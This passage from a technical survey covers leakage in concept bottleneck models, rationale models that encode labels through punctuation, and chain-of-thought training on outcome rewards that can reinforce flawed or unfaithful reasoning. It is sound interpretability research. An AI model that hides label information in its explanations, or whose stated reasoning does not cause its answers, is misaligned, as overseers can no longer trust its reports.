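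The addition result depends on a term in the concept bottleneck's training that rewards spreading predictions evenly over the concept values. Without this term, the model still scored 0.98 on the labels, but its score fell to 0.74 on the concepts and 0.37 on the rule. The theorem covers only perfect fits, so a model that scores 0.98 on the labels can learn poor concepts even on a task with no shortcuts.

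Concept labels don't settle the rule either. On the version of the task that leaves out even–odd pairs, a bottleneck without any concept labels scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind, as a model that subtracts would. With every concept labelled, the second score rose only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the rule was also trained directly on true digits and their labels, including the missing combinations. (A later section covers how many concept labels a model needs.)

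### What a score can carry besides its name

Labelled concepts do not prevent leakage, where a concept score carries information about the label that the concept itself does not. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, and its only concept is "has wings". Both species have wings, so the true concept cannot help tell them apart. But if the extractor gives one species a score of 0.6 and the other 0.9, both scores mean yes, and a rule with a cut-off at 0.75 separates the species perfectly.

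*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the score and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the wings example, one bit of uncertainty remains given the concept and none given the score, so the leakage is one bit.

Joint training encourages this. If both species had a score of 0.9, the average concept loss would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Lowering one species' score to 0.6 raises the average to 0.31 but reduces the label loss from ln 2, about 0.69, to almost zero, so the total loss falls even when λ is 1. When λ is 0.01, the increase in concept loss has a negligible effect on the total. Sequential training can leak as well, because an extractor trained only on concept labels may still be more confident about some species than others, and the rule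 can learn to use the difference.

The incentive is strongest when the concepts leave out something important. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. If the model can infer from its input whether the cancer has spread, it may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for no medical reason.

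### Rounding the scores and adding unnamed dimensions

One remedy is to pass the rule only a yes or no for each concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares these hard concepts with soft ones, which pass on the probabilities. In its hard models, the extractor learns only from concept labels and the rule only from true concepts. To predict a label, the model draws many sets of yes-or-no values from the extractor and averages the rule's predictions over them. This average approximates the sum in the marginal likelihood.

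The table gives their results on the birds. In the middle column, a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 attributes are right. This is a strict standard. The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained gets 3.1% of attributes wrong on average, which is between three and four mistakes per photograph.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
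| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each attribute predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At λ = 0.01, the soft model almost never got all the attributes right but still predicted the species correctly four times out of five, so its scores must have carried information about the species in some other form. The effect was milder on a second data set, in which the label is a score for how ill a hospital patient is. There, as λ fell from 1 to 0.01, the share of cases with every concept right fell from 38.7% to 32.1%, while label accuracy barely changed.

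The gap between soft and hard models is harder to attribute to leakage, because the soft independent model also trains its extractor without the species labels, yet it scored 20 points below the hard model on the attributes. On the birds, the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may explain part of the difference. The last row isolates the effect of predicting attributes one after another, which lets the extractor learn which ones occur together. This closed most of the remaining gap in species accuracy.

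Hard concepts can't make up for concepts missing from the list. Havasi and colleagues therefore trained models on only some of the concepts and added unnamed yes-or-no values, 100 for the birds and 20 for the patients, whose meanings weren't set in advance. These models predicted labels about as well as leaky soft ones. When they averaged out the unnamed values, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without them. The unnamed values had apparently carried the information that would otherwise have leaked through the named concepts. The named concepts still don't fully explain the predictions, but comparing predictions with and without the unnamed values gives an estimate of how much they leave out.

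Rounding alone may not prevent leakage if the extractor also learns from the labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), an early paper on leakage, warns that it may persist even with hard concepts. For example, an extractor could output "has a tail" for every dog and "no tail" for every cat, which would reveal the species even though the values are rounded.

### Correcting a concept and recomputing the label

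A concept intervention directly tests whether more accurate concepts give a concept bottleneck model more accurate labels. A person replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the rule recomputes the label. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the 10 concepts in each X-ray, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But for a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. Havasi and colleagues saw the same effect in their soft sequential and joint models, which still got labels wrong when given every true concept.

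If changing a concept's score changes the label, the model used that score, which is evidence of faithfulness. This is expected in a strict bottleneck, where the label depends only on the concepts, but some designs only look like strict bottlenecks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four architectures, each trained once. One had a leakage score of 0.0017, far below the 0.0523 of an ordinary concept bottleneck model, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An intervention could reveal that the concepts had almost no effect on the label, which the leakage score could not show.

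If replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones makes the labels more accurate, the rule must be using the scores roughly as their names suggest. This is evidence that the rule is correct, but not that the extractor is, because the correction overwrites the extractor's output. Suppose the extractor detects "bone spur" by a metal token that one hospital leaves on its scans. A radiologist can correct the mistake and get the right grade, but the extractor will make the same mistake on the next scan with a token. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the learned concepts back to the images and found nothing meaningful that they corresponded to.

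A failed correction is more ambiguous. It may have erased leaked information. For example, setting "has wings" to 1 for both species can remove the difference in scores that the rule used to tell them apart. The new value may also not have appeared in the rule's training data. For bird models whose scores have no fixed maximum, Koh and colleagues replaced a score with the 95th percentile of its training values to mean yes and the 5th to mean no, and they suspected that this arbitrary choice contributed to the failures. Corrections worked better in a joint model whose rule received probabilities, although its species error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Neither kind of failure shows that the model didn't use its concepts, because it still computed the label from their scores.

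Leakage and useful corrections may also be compatible. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is often necessary for accurate labels. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must get that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes also training the model to predict well when all its concepts are set to their true values, so that corrections keep working. Without a complete list, the paper adds, even a model with no leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

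That last point is doubtful for hard bottlenecks, because their stated concepts account for the prediction, though not for the true label. Tolerating leakage makes sense for a doctor who mainly wants an accurate grade that responds to corrections. But a doctor who wants to know why the model recommended a treatment would still be misled if the score for tumour grade also encoded the spread of the cancer.

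The soft bird models computed every species from their 112 scores, and the model that subtracts computes every label from its two symbols. A bottleneck's architecture can guarantee that the label comes from the model's concepts, but not that a score named "has wings" tracks wings, or that it tracks only wings.

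## Selecting the words that justify a classification

A rationale model classifies a text and shows which words it based the classification on. Like a concept bottleneck model, it predicts the label from a narrow intermediate representation, but this one consists of words copied from the input instead of scores for named concepts. Readers therefore don't have to work out what a word like "great" stands for. The model can still select the wrong words, or use plausible words as a code for the label.

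Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the standard design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They used 1.58 million reviews from a beer website, where reviewers write about a beer and rate it overall and on appearance, smell, palate and taste. If the model predicts five stars for appearance, it should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training reviews have no labels showing which words to select.

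### An extractor and a predictor

One network, the extractor, reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept. Random draws from these probabilities produce a mask m, which is 1 for every kept word and 0 for every other word. The rationale is

z = m ⊙ x = (m₁x₁, m₂x₂, …, m_l x_l)

where x_t is the vector that represents the t-th word, so the masked words become zeros. A second network, the predictor, receives only z and outputs the label.

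The extractor could satisfy the predictor by keeping the entire review, so Lei and colleagues added a penalty for long or scattered selections:

Ω(m) = λ₁ Σ_t m_t + λ₂ Σ_t |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The first sum counts the kept words, and the second counts the switches between kept and masked words. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review give sums of 3 and 2, while three isolated words give 3 and 6 and are therefore penalized more.

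An average review has 145 words and therefore about 4 × 10^43 possible masks, too many to sum over. Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks for each review and trained the extractor with REINFORCE, giving higher rewards to masks with lower loss. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns that these estimates can vary widely because the samples cover so little of the space. Many later systems use Gumbel-softmax instead, which replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number close to 0 or 1 so that gradients can pass through it.

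This objective averages the predictor's loss over the masks, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the probabilities the predictor gives the label and then takes the logarithm. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the label, minimising the average is the same as maximising the variational lower bound with q set to the extractor's distribution. Every mask the extractor is likely to draw must therefore be enough on its own to predict the label.

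### The mutual-information objective

Apart from the penalties, training looks for the selection with the highest mutual information with the label:

max I(Y; Z) = max [H(Y) − H(Y | Z)]

Here Z is the selected words, and H is the remaining uncertainty, as in the formula for leakage. H(Y) depends only on the data, so training just has to reduce H(Y | Z), which the predictor's loss approximates.

The objective rewards any words that predict the label, whatever the reason. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) gives a simplified example in which half the smell ratings are positive. The comment about smell agrees with the smell rating 90% of the time, and the comment about taste 85% of the time. The smell comment therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the rating, and the taste comment provides 0.39 bits. If their errors are independent, the two comments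 together provide 0.68 bits.

The smell comment alone therefore beats the taste comment, but only with enough data. In a simulation with 35 observations, the selection rule picked the taste comment about 27% of the time. If the penalties are weak enough to allow two sentences, including both comments gives a better value of the objective.

### When the data already contain a misleading pattern

Taste comments predict smell ratings because both depend on the beer. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) gives the example of a reputable brand, whose beers tend to score well on every aspect. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) adds that such correlations create many local optima, where training can get stuck on the wrong aspect.

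Lei and colleagues knew about this problem. The correlation between pairs of ratings averaged 63.5%, so for each aspect they kept only 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of the target rating. Of the words selected by models trained on these reviews, between 80% and 96% came from sentences about the right aspect. They left out taste because, even in the reviews kept for it, the taste rating had a correlation of over 50% with the overall rating.

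Other researchers try to remove the misleading pattern during training. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides the data into groups and looks for words whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) edits the reviews instead. It takes a positive review such as "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific", changes "great" to "awful", and labels the new version negative. The taste comment now appears once with each label, so it no longer provides information about smell.

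To make this edit, an algorithm has to know which sentence is about smell, which is what the extractor was supposed to learn. Plyler and Chi start with an imperfect extractor and work in rounds. In each round, they replace the sentence the extractor selects in a review with one it selects from a review with the opposite label, add the edited reviews to the data, and train a new extractor. Some wrong edits do little harm. If the extractor mistakenly selects the taste sentence and the algorithm replaces it with "It smells terrible", the edited review contradicts itself but doesn't teach the model that bad taste means a bad smell rating.

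The table gives the average percentage of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked, over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Target aspect | Standard training | One round of edits | Repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer palate | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
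| Hotel location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

The gains for smell and location are convincing, but the results for palate and cleanliness vary too much between runs to support a firm conclusion. The theory predicts such mixed results, because the process improves the extractor only if its initial error is below a threshold. Above the threshold, each round of edits weakens the evidence for the right aspect, and the extractor ends up selecting text about the wrong one. On restaurant reviews written by a language model, the extractor ended up selecting comments about food in two of three runs and comments about another aspect in the third.

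### When the extractor creates the pattern

The extractor can also make a meaningless token predict the label. Suppose every review contains a full stop and a comma, and the extractor can determine from the whole text whether a review is negative or positive. It can then keep only the full stop in negative reviews and only the comma in positive ones.

| | In the full reviews | In the rationales |
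|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews with a full stop | 100% | 100% |
| Positive reviews with a full stop | 100% | 0% |
| Information about the label from a full stop's presence | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The extractor has classified the review itself and used a full stop to encode its answer. The predictor receives the full stop and correctly predicts "negative". This rationale is as short as possible and has the highest possible mutual information with the label, so neither the objective nor the penalties discourage it. Removing the correlations between aspects doesn't help, because the full stop is not correlated with the label in the original data.

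In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) use the term degeneration for when an extractor signals the label through which words it keeps, regardless of their meaning. In their example, the extractor keeps the first word of a review for one label and the last word for the other. They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and train the extractor to make that network fail. If the extractor keeps only punctuation, the third network can easily predict the label because it sees all the opinions in the review.

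*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a code can develop from a chance pattern in the extractor's selections. The predictor learns the probability of a label given the selected words and the current extractor, not the probability in the original data. If an early extractor happens to keep full stops slightly more often in negative reviews, the predictor can learn to associate full stops with the negative label. Its feedback then rewards the extractor for keeping them in negative reviews even more often.

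In one experiment, the extractor kept about 10% of each review but received no feedback about the labels. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training set for smell, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The fragments contained little real evidence, since the full-review predictor was only about 58% accurate on them.

The fragment predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns. The extractor had no way to learn a code, because it received no feedback from the labels. The experiment therefore shows only one half of the feedback loop, that predictors can learn from meaningless selections. The 58% may understate the evidence in the fragments, because the full-review predictor had never trained on fragments.

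### Detecting the code and training against it

Liu, Niu and colleagues test the predictor more directly with an attacker, a second extractor that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "negative", the attacker can select the full stop in a positive review and change the label. This is harder when the predictor relies on opinions about smell, because a favourable review often contains no unfavourable opinion about smell to select.

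They then train the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% when given the attacker's selection. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. As the predictor stops responding to punctuation, selecting it no longer helps the extractor.

Negative reviews may contain some praise, so this could also teach the predictor to ignore real evidence. But suppose the phrase "smells great" appears equally often in the extractor's selections from positive reviews and the attacker's selections from negative ones. The extractor's selections train the predictor towards a probability of 1 for "positive", and the attacker's towards 0.5. The best compromise is 0.75, so the phrase still counts as positive. The probability is higher if the phrase is more common in positive reviews.

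The attacker flipped a large share of the standard model's predictions. The extra training reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%, but the predictor had trained against this kind of attacker, and a different one might still find a code.

The main results are for hotel reviews and for beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed most of the correlation between aspects. The models selected about 10% of the words, and an F1 score from 0 to 100 measures how closely their selections agree with human selections.

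| Data set | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, with attacker | Agreement, standard | Agreement, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer smell | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

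On hotel service, agreement rose by 13.6 points while accuracy fell slightly, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of rationale quality. On three of the six data sets, the method also scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model fine-tuned on the same labels.

However, each text result comes from a single training run, and the standard hotel scores come from an earlier paper. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the first paper, reports averages over five runs on four of the six data sets, with about 15% of the words selected. In those results, training with the attacker raised agreement by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. The comparison is inexact because the selections differ in length, but the large gains in the table are probably partly due to the particular runs and baselines.

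### Rewarding the rest of the rationale

Mutual information also undervalues redundant evidence. Liu, Deng and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that calls the food delicious and then says the reviewer likes it very much. Either statement is enough to predict a positive label, so once the extractor has found one, it gains little by adding the other. In the beer example, the taste comment provides 0.39 bits by itself but adds only 0.15 bits once the smell comment has been selected.

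To measure this effect, they replaced some words in human-selected rationales with random words from the same review. The predictor's loss fell as the share of real rationale words rose, but it fell more slowly above about 60%. An extractor that has found most of the rationale therefore receives only a weak signal to find the rest.

Their alternative still trains the predictor on the labels, but it trains the extractor to maximise the norm (length) of the vector that the predictor's network computes from the selected words. A trained network tends to produce longer vectors for inputs with features it has learned to use than for unfamiliar inputs. In their measurements, the norm kept rising as the rationale became more complete, and it rose faster near the end.

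| Agreement with human selections, average of five runs | Mutual information | With attacker | Norm | Norm and mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining mutual information with the norm works best, presumably because mutual information gives a strong signal early in training and the norm gives one later. On artificial graphs, where the rationale is a set of nodes, the norm raised the score from 36.4 to 40.2. It isn't clear that the norm prevents codes, though, because a full stop may well produce a long vector if the predictor has already learned to use full stops.

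### What the scores measure

The scores in these tables compare the words the model selects with those a human annotator marks. Suppose the annotator marks 10 words and the model selects 8, including 6 that the annotator marked. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score, which combines them, is 67%.

This overlap measures plausibility, or whether the model selects what a person would select. It measures correctness only if the annotator marked the words that produced the label. The beer reviews only approximate this, because the annotators marked sentences by topic and the reviewers presumably based their ratings on the beer, not on their own text. Yu and colleagues also point out that one sentence with a clear opinion often covers an aspect, so a model can score well just by recognising the topic.

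Precision alone can even reward a code. Lei and colleagues counted every word in a sentence about the right aspect as correct, so a full stop from that sentence could count too. Recall would expose such a short selection, but it depends heavily on length. Human selections for beer appearance cover 18.5% of the words on average. A model that selects 10% can reach a recall of at most about 54% and an F1 score of about 70, even if every word is right. Scores are therefore comparable only between selections of similar length. (Using human selections for training is a separate matter, covered in a later section.)

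The other two common measures need no annotator. Sufficiency asks whether the selected words alone give the same prediction as the full text. Comprehensiveness asks how much harder it is to predict the label after removing them. Yu and colleagues define the two conditions as

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X) and H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

where R is the rationale, Rᶜ is the rest of the text and h is a chosen margin. These conditions concern how much information the words contain, so they test faithfulness only when someone applies them to the model's own predictions.

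The table shows both measures for the beer example, where the comment about smell is the correct rationale for the smell rating. In the last row, the extractor keeps a full stop or a comma to indicate the more likely label.

| Selected words | Bits in the selection | Bits in the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment | 0.53 | 0.39 | +0.14 |
| Taste comment | 0.39 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Both comments | 0.68 | 0 | +0.68 |
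| Punctuation used as a code | 0.53 | 0.68 | −0.15 |

The code scores as well as the correct comment if only the information in the selection is measured. Also measuring the information in the rest of the text exposes the code, but it favours selecting both comments over selecting only the correct one. Neither measure can distinguish a cause of the label from something that merely occurs alongside it. Plyler and Chi tried the third network from Yu and colleagues, and precision was lower than with standard training on four of their six human-written data sets. On smell, it fell from 56.0% to 50.8%. Results varied a lot between runs, but a preference for correlated aspects would explain the drop.

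A rationale model's predictor sees only the selected words, but its extractor reads every word, so the design does not guarantee faithfulness. If the extractor keeps a full stop because it read an insult, the full stop becomes a code for the label, and the rationale omits the insult that determined it. Liu, Niu and colleagues repeat the common claim that unselected words make no contribution to the prediction, which is true of the predictor but not of the whole model. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2022), who argue that some proposed remedies cannot guarantee that such codes will not appear.

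## Learning chains of thought from final answers

A rationale model can only copy words from its input, but a language model can write out its reasons in a chain of thought before it answers. If the training data contain only questions and final answers, the chain is the latent variable z and the final answer is y. The marginal likelihood then sums the probabilities of all chains that lead to the right answer, including those that reason badly.

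*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a mathematics competition problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than the squared length of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The language model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but its final answer, 480, was correct.

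Such chains can outnumber the correct ones, meaning those whose reasoning is valid and complete. Suppose a model writes 100 chains for one question.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 correct chains | 18 | 2 |
| 80 flawed chains | 24 | 56 |

The two correct chains with wrong answers could be due to slips in writing down the result. The label rules out 58 chains. Of the 42 that remain, 24 are flawed, so a sample from the posterior has a 57% chance of being flawed. These 24 chains correspond to spurious programs.

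### Collecting chains that reach the right answer

STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", is an early method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Phan and colleagues describe it, the model writes one chain for each training question, always choosing the most probable next word. If the chain leads to a wrong answer, the model can write another with the right answer given as a hint. It then trains only on the chains that reached the right answer.

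STaR trains for many steps on one set of chains before it collects new ones. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues, the model nearly memorised the first set and then repeated it in the next round. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, STaR found a successful chain for only 80.2% of the training questions and in effect ignored the rest.

Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, stores one chain for each question. In every round, the model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored chains. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by repeatedly updating earlier samples. If the model answers a question correctly once in 50 attempts, that question gets a new chain about every 50 rounds, and the model keeps training on the old chain until then.

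The basic version of TRICE ignores new chains with wrong answers. A refined version also learns from them, by subtracting a multiple β of the new chain's gradient, where β is roughly the model's current success rate. If β is 0.7, a new chain with the right answer gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. If its answer is wrong, the stored chain keeps its full weight and the new chain gets a weight of −0.7, which makes it less probable. The subtraction reduces the noise in the updates. It doesn't change their expected direction, because it averages to zero over the model's own samples.

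On GSM8K, the refined version answered 74.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.5% for STaR and 58.6% for a model trained on human-written chains. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human text puts too much weight on style, because the wording of an argument takes far more information to specify than the argument itself. Sampling four chains per question and training on the successful ones scored higher still, at 77.9%. But on 27 other reasoning tasks, TRICE scored 72.8% and this simpler method 64.6%. A model trained to answer these tasks without a chain scored 70.4%.

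These figures measure only the answers. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning, and they mention that their procedure sometimes produces right answers for the wrong reasons.

### Learning to sample from the posterior

Hu and colleagues trained the model itself to sample from the posterior instead of storing successful chains. This is called amortised inference, because the search takes place during training and the model can afterwards write a suitable chain in one pass. Their objective trains the model to write each chain with a probability proportional to the one the original model gives to that chain followed by the right answer. The right answer is unlikely to follow a chain that points to a wrong one, so the model learns to write such chains rarely.

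They tested this on addition and subtraction with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time, so the chain of thought has to break each problem into steps. The model had 50 worked examples and 1,000 examples with only final answers, all with three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
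| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Amortised inference | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, found chains that earned high rewards but were not valid calculator commands. Hu and colleagues partly blame the reward, which came from a model that could not distinguish good chains from bad. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well reinforcement learning works with a reliable check of the answer.

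A variational method from September 2025 returns to the design with two networks. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the second network the question and a correct answer as a hint, and it writes several chains. The main model then trains on these chains with weights proportional to

[p(z | x) / q(z | x, y)]^(1/length) × (share of right answers after z)

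Here p is the main model's probability for the chain and q is the second network's. The first factor is small if the main model would hardly ever write the chain without the hint. The exponent adjusts the ratio p/q for length so that long chains remain usable. If every word in a 1,000-word chain has a ratio of 0.99, the full product is about 0.00004, while the adjusted ratio is 0.99. The adjustment makes the weights more stable but introduces some bias. The second factor is the main model's success rate when it reads the chain and answers several times. Three chains with adjusted ratios of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 and success rates of 100%, 50% and 0% would get 65%, 35% and 0% of the weight.

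When Phan and colleagues tried two networks, the second learned to append the right answer to unrelated reasoning. Zhou and colleagues train their second network on chains that the main model wrote without seeing the answer, again weighted by success rate, which should make the second network less likely to learn this. They report consistent improvements on mathematics, coding and science questions. They also show that training on filtered chains favours easy questions, as policy gradient does.

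| Method | Treatment of a chain that leads to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| STaR | Discards it |
| TRICE, basic version | Ignores it and reuses the stored chain |
| TRICE, refined version | Reuses the stored chain and makes the wrong one less probable |
| Amortised inference | Trains the model to write it rarely |
| Variational method | Gives it a weight near zero |

None of these methods checks the reasoning. The last two can favour correct chains if flawed ones make the right answer less likely, but they do not penalise a flawed chain that reliably produces the right answer.

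### Why outcome rewards might favour correct reasoning

Developers now commonly train language models by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the GRPO algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

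Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the example with 100 chains, the mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is √(0.42 × 0.58), or about 0.49. A response with the right answer therefore has an advantage of +1.18, and one with a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.85.

Wen and colleagues prove that this procedure favours correct reasoning on average. Let c be the share of correct chains, α the probability that a correct chain reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect chain. They assume that α is greater than β, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. The mean reward is

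μ = cα + (1 − c)β

Writing σ for the standard deviation, the average advantages are

correct chains: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

incorrect chains: (β − μ) / σ = −c(α − β) / σ

The average advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones whenever α is greater than β. In the example, c is 0.2, α is 18/20 = 0.9 and β is 24/80 = 0.3, so the average advantages are about +0.97 for correct chains and −0.24 for incorrect ones. Even a model whose chains are usually incorrect should therefore improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct chains rises steadily, and expect the gap between α and β to widen as it does.

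### A flawed chain that always works

The theorem compares averages, and β combines very different chains. In the example, 24 of the flawed chains reached the right answer and 56 did not. Suppose the 24 follow a shortcut that always works on this question, and the 56 follow methods that never work on it.

| Kind of chain | Share of chains | Chance of the right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
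| Correct | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Flawed, always works | 24% | 100% | +1.18 |
| Flawed, never works | 56% | 0% | −0.85 |

The two flawed kinds of reasoning still have an average advantage of −0.24, consistent with the theorem. But the shortcut has the highest advantage in the table, so training reinforces it more strongly than correct reasoning.

The assumption that α is greater than β can also fail during training. Suppose the flawed chains that never reach the right answer have disappeared, while correct chains and shortcut chains remain in their original ratio of 20 to 24. Every remaining flawed chain reaches the right answer, so β is now 1 while α is still 0.9. The average advantage of a correct chain becomes −0.26, and training starts to remove correct reasoning. If the model had meanwhile learned to avoid slips after correct reasoning, α would also be 1, all the rewards would be equal,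 and the updates for this question would stop with the shortcut still in place.

The proof relies only on correct chains reaching the right answer more often than other chains. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" with "long" to explain why chains grow longer during training. The same argument applies to any property that accompanies right answers, including the use of a shortcut. They acknowledge that their assumption may fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect chains. They suggest adding human feedback or guidance from other models' chains.

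Training on many questions might remove a shortcut that works on only a few of them, just as it can remove some spurious programs. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, so it has to be measured experimentally.

### Grading the chain along with the answer

Wen and colleagues tested their claim amid a dispute about what this kind of training achieves. In 2025, Yue and colleagues had measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. They found that a trained model beats the original when each gets one attempt, but that the original catches up when both get many. They interpreted this to mean that the original model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning and training only makes them more frequent.

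Wen and colleagues replied that Pass@K also counts lucky answers, and proposed CoT-Pass@K, which requires an attempt with both a right answer and a correct chain. If n of G sampled responses qualify, both measures have the form

1 − (ways to choose K of the G − n others) / (ways to choose K of all G)

Suppose 4 of 10 responses have the right answer, but only one of those 4 has a correct chain of thought. Pass@2 is then 1 − 15/45, or 67%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 36/45, or 20%.

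One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics by outcome rewards. On the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems, the original model caught up in Pass@K as K increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they were published after the original model's training data was collected. The benefit of training was less clear on two easier sets, and training showed no benefit on a set with many physics questions.

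They also repeated the training to see when the change happened. From the first steps, correct reasoning became more common among right answers, on both easy and hard training questions. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. This fits the example above, since an outcome reward cannot improve the chains for a question once all the answers are right.

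These results rely on another language model to judge the chains, one with 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the model that wrote them. It checked each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for chains that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. If each check independently had a 10% chance of accepting a flawed chain, only 0.1% of flawed chains would pass all three, but repeating the check does not catch errors that the judge makes every time. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, though they call it fallible. In one published case, it finds two wrong entries in a matrix but gives the wrong position for at least one of them.

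The judge is also instructed to count missing steps as errors, so a model that learned to write out more steps could score higher without reasoning any better. The gap on the AIME problems is good evidence that the trained model writes more complete and valid solutions, but it does not show that the model's answers depend on them.

### Whether the answer depends on the chain

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this dependence directly. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts the chain off after k words and makes the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T is the probability after the full chain of T words, the score is

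(1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

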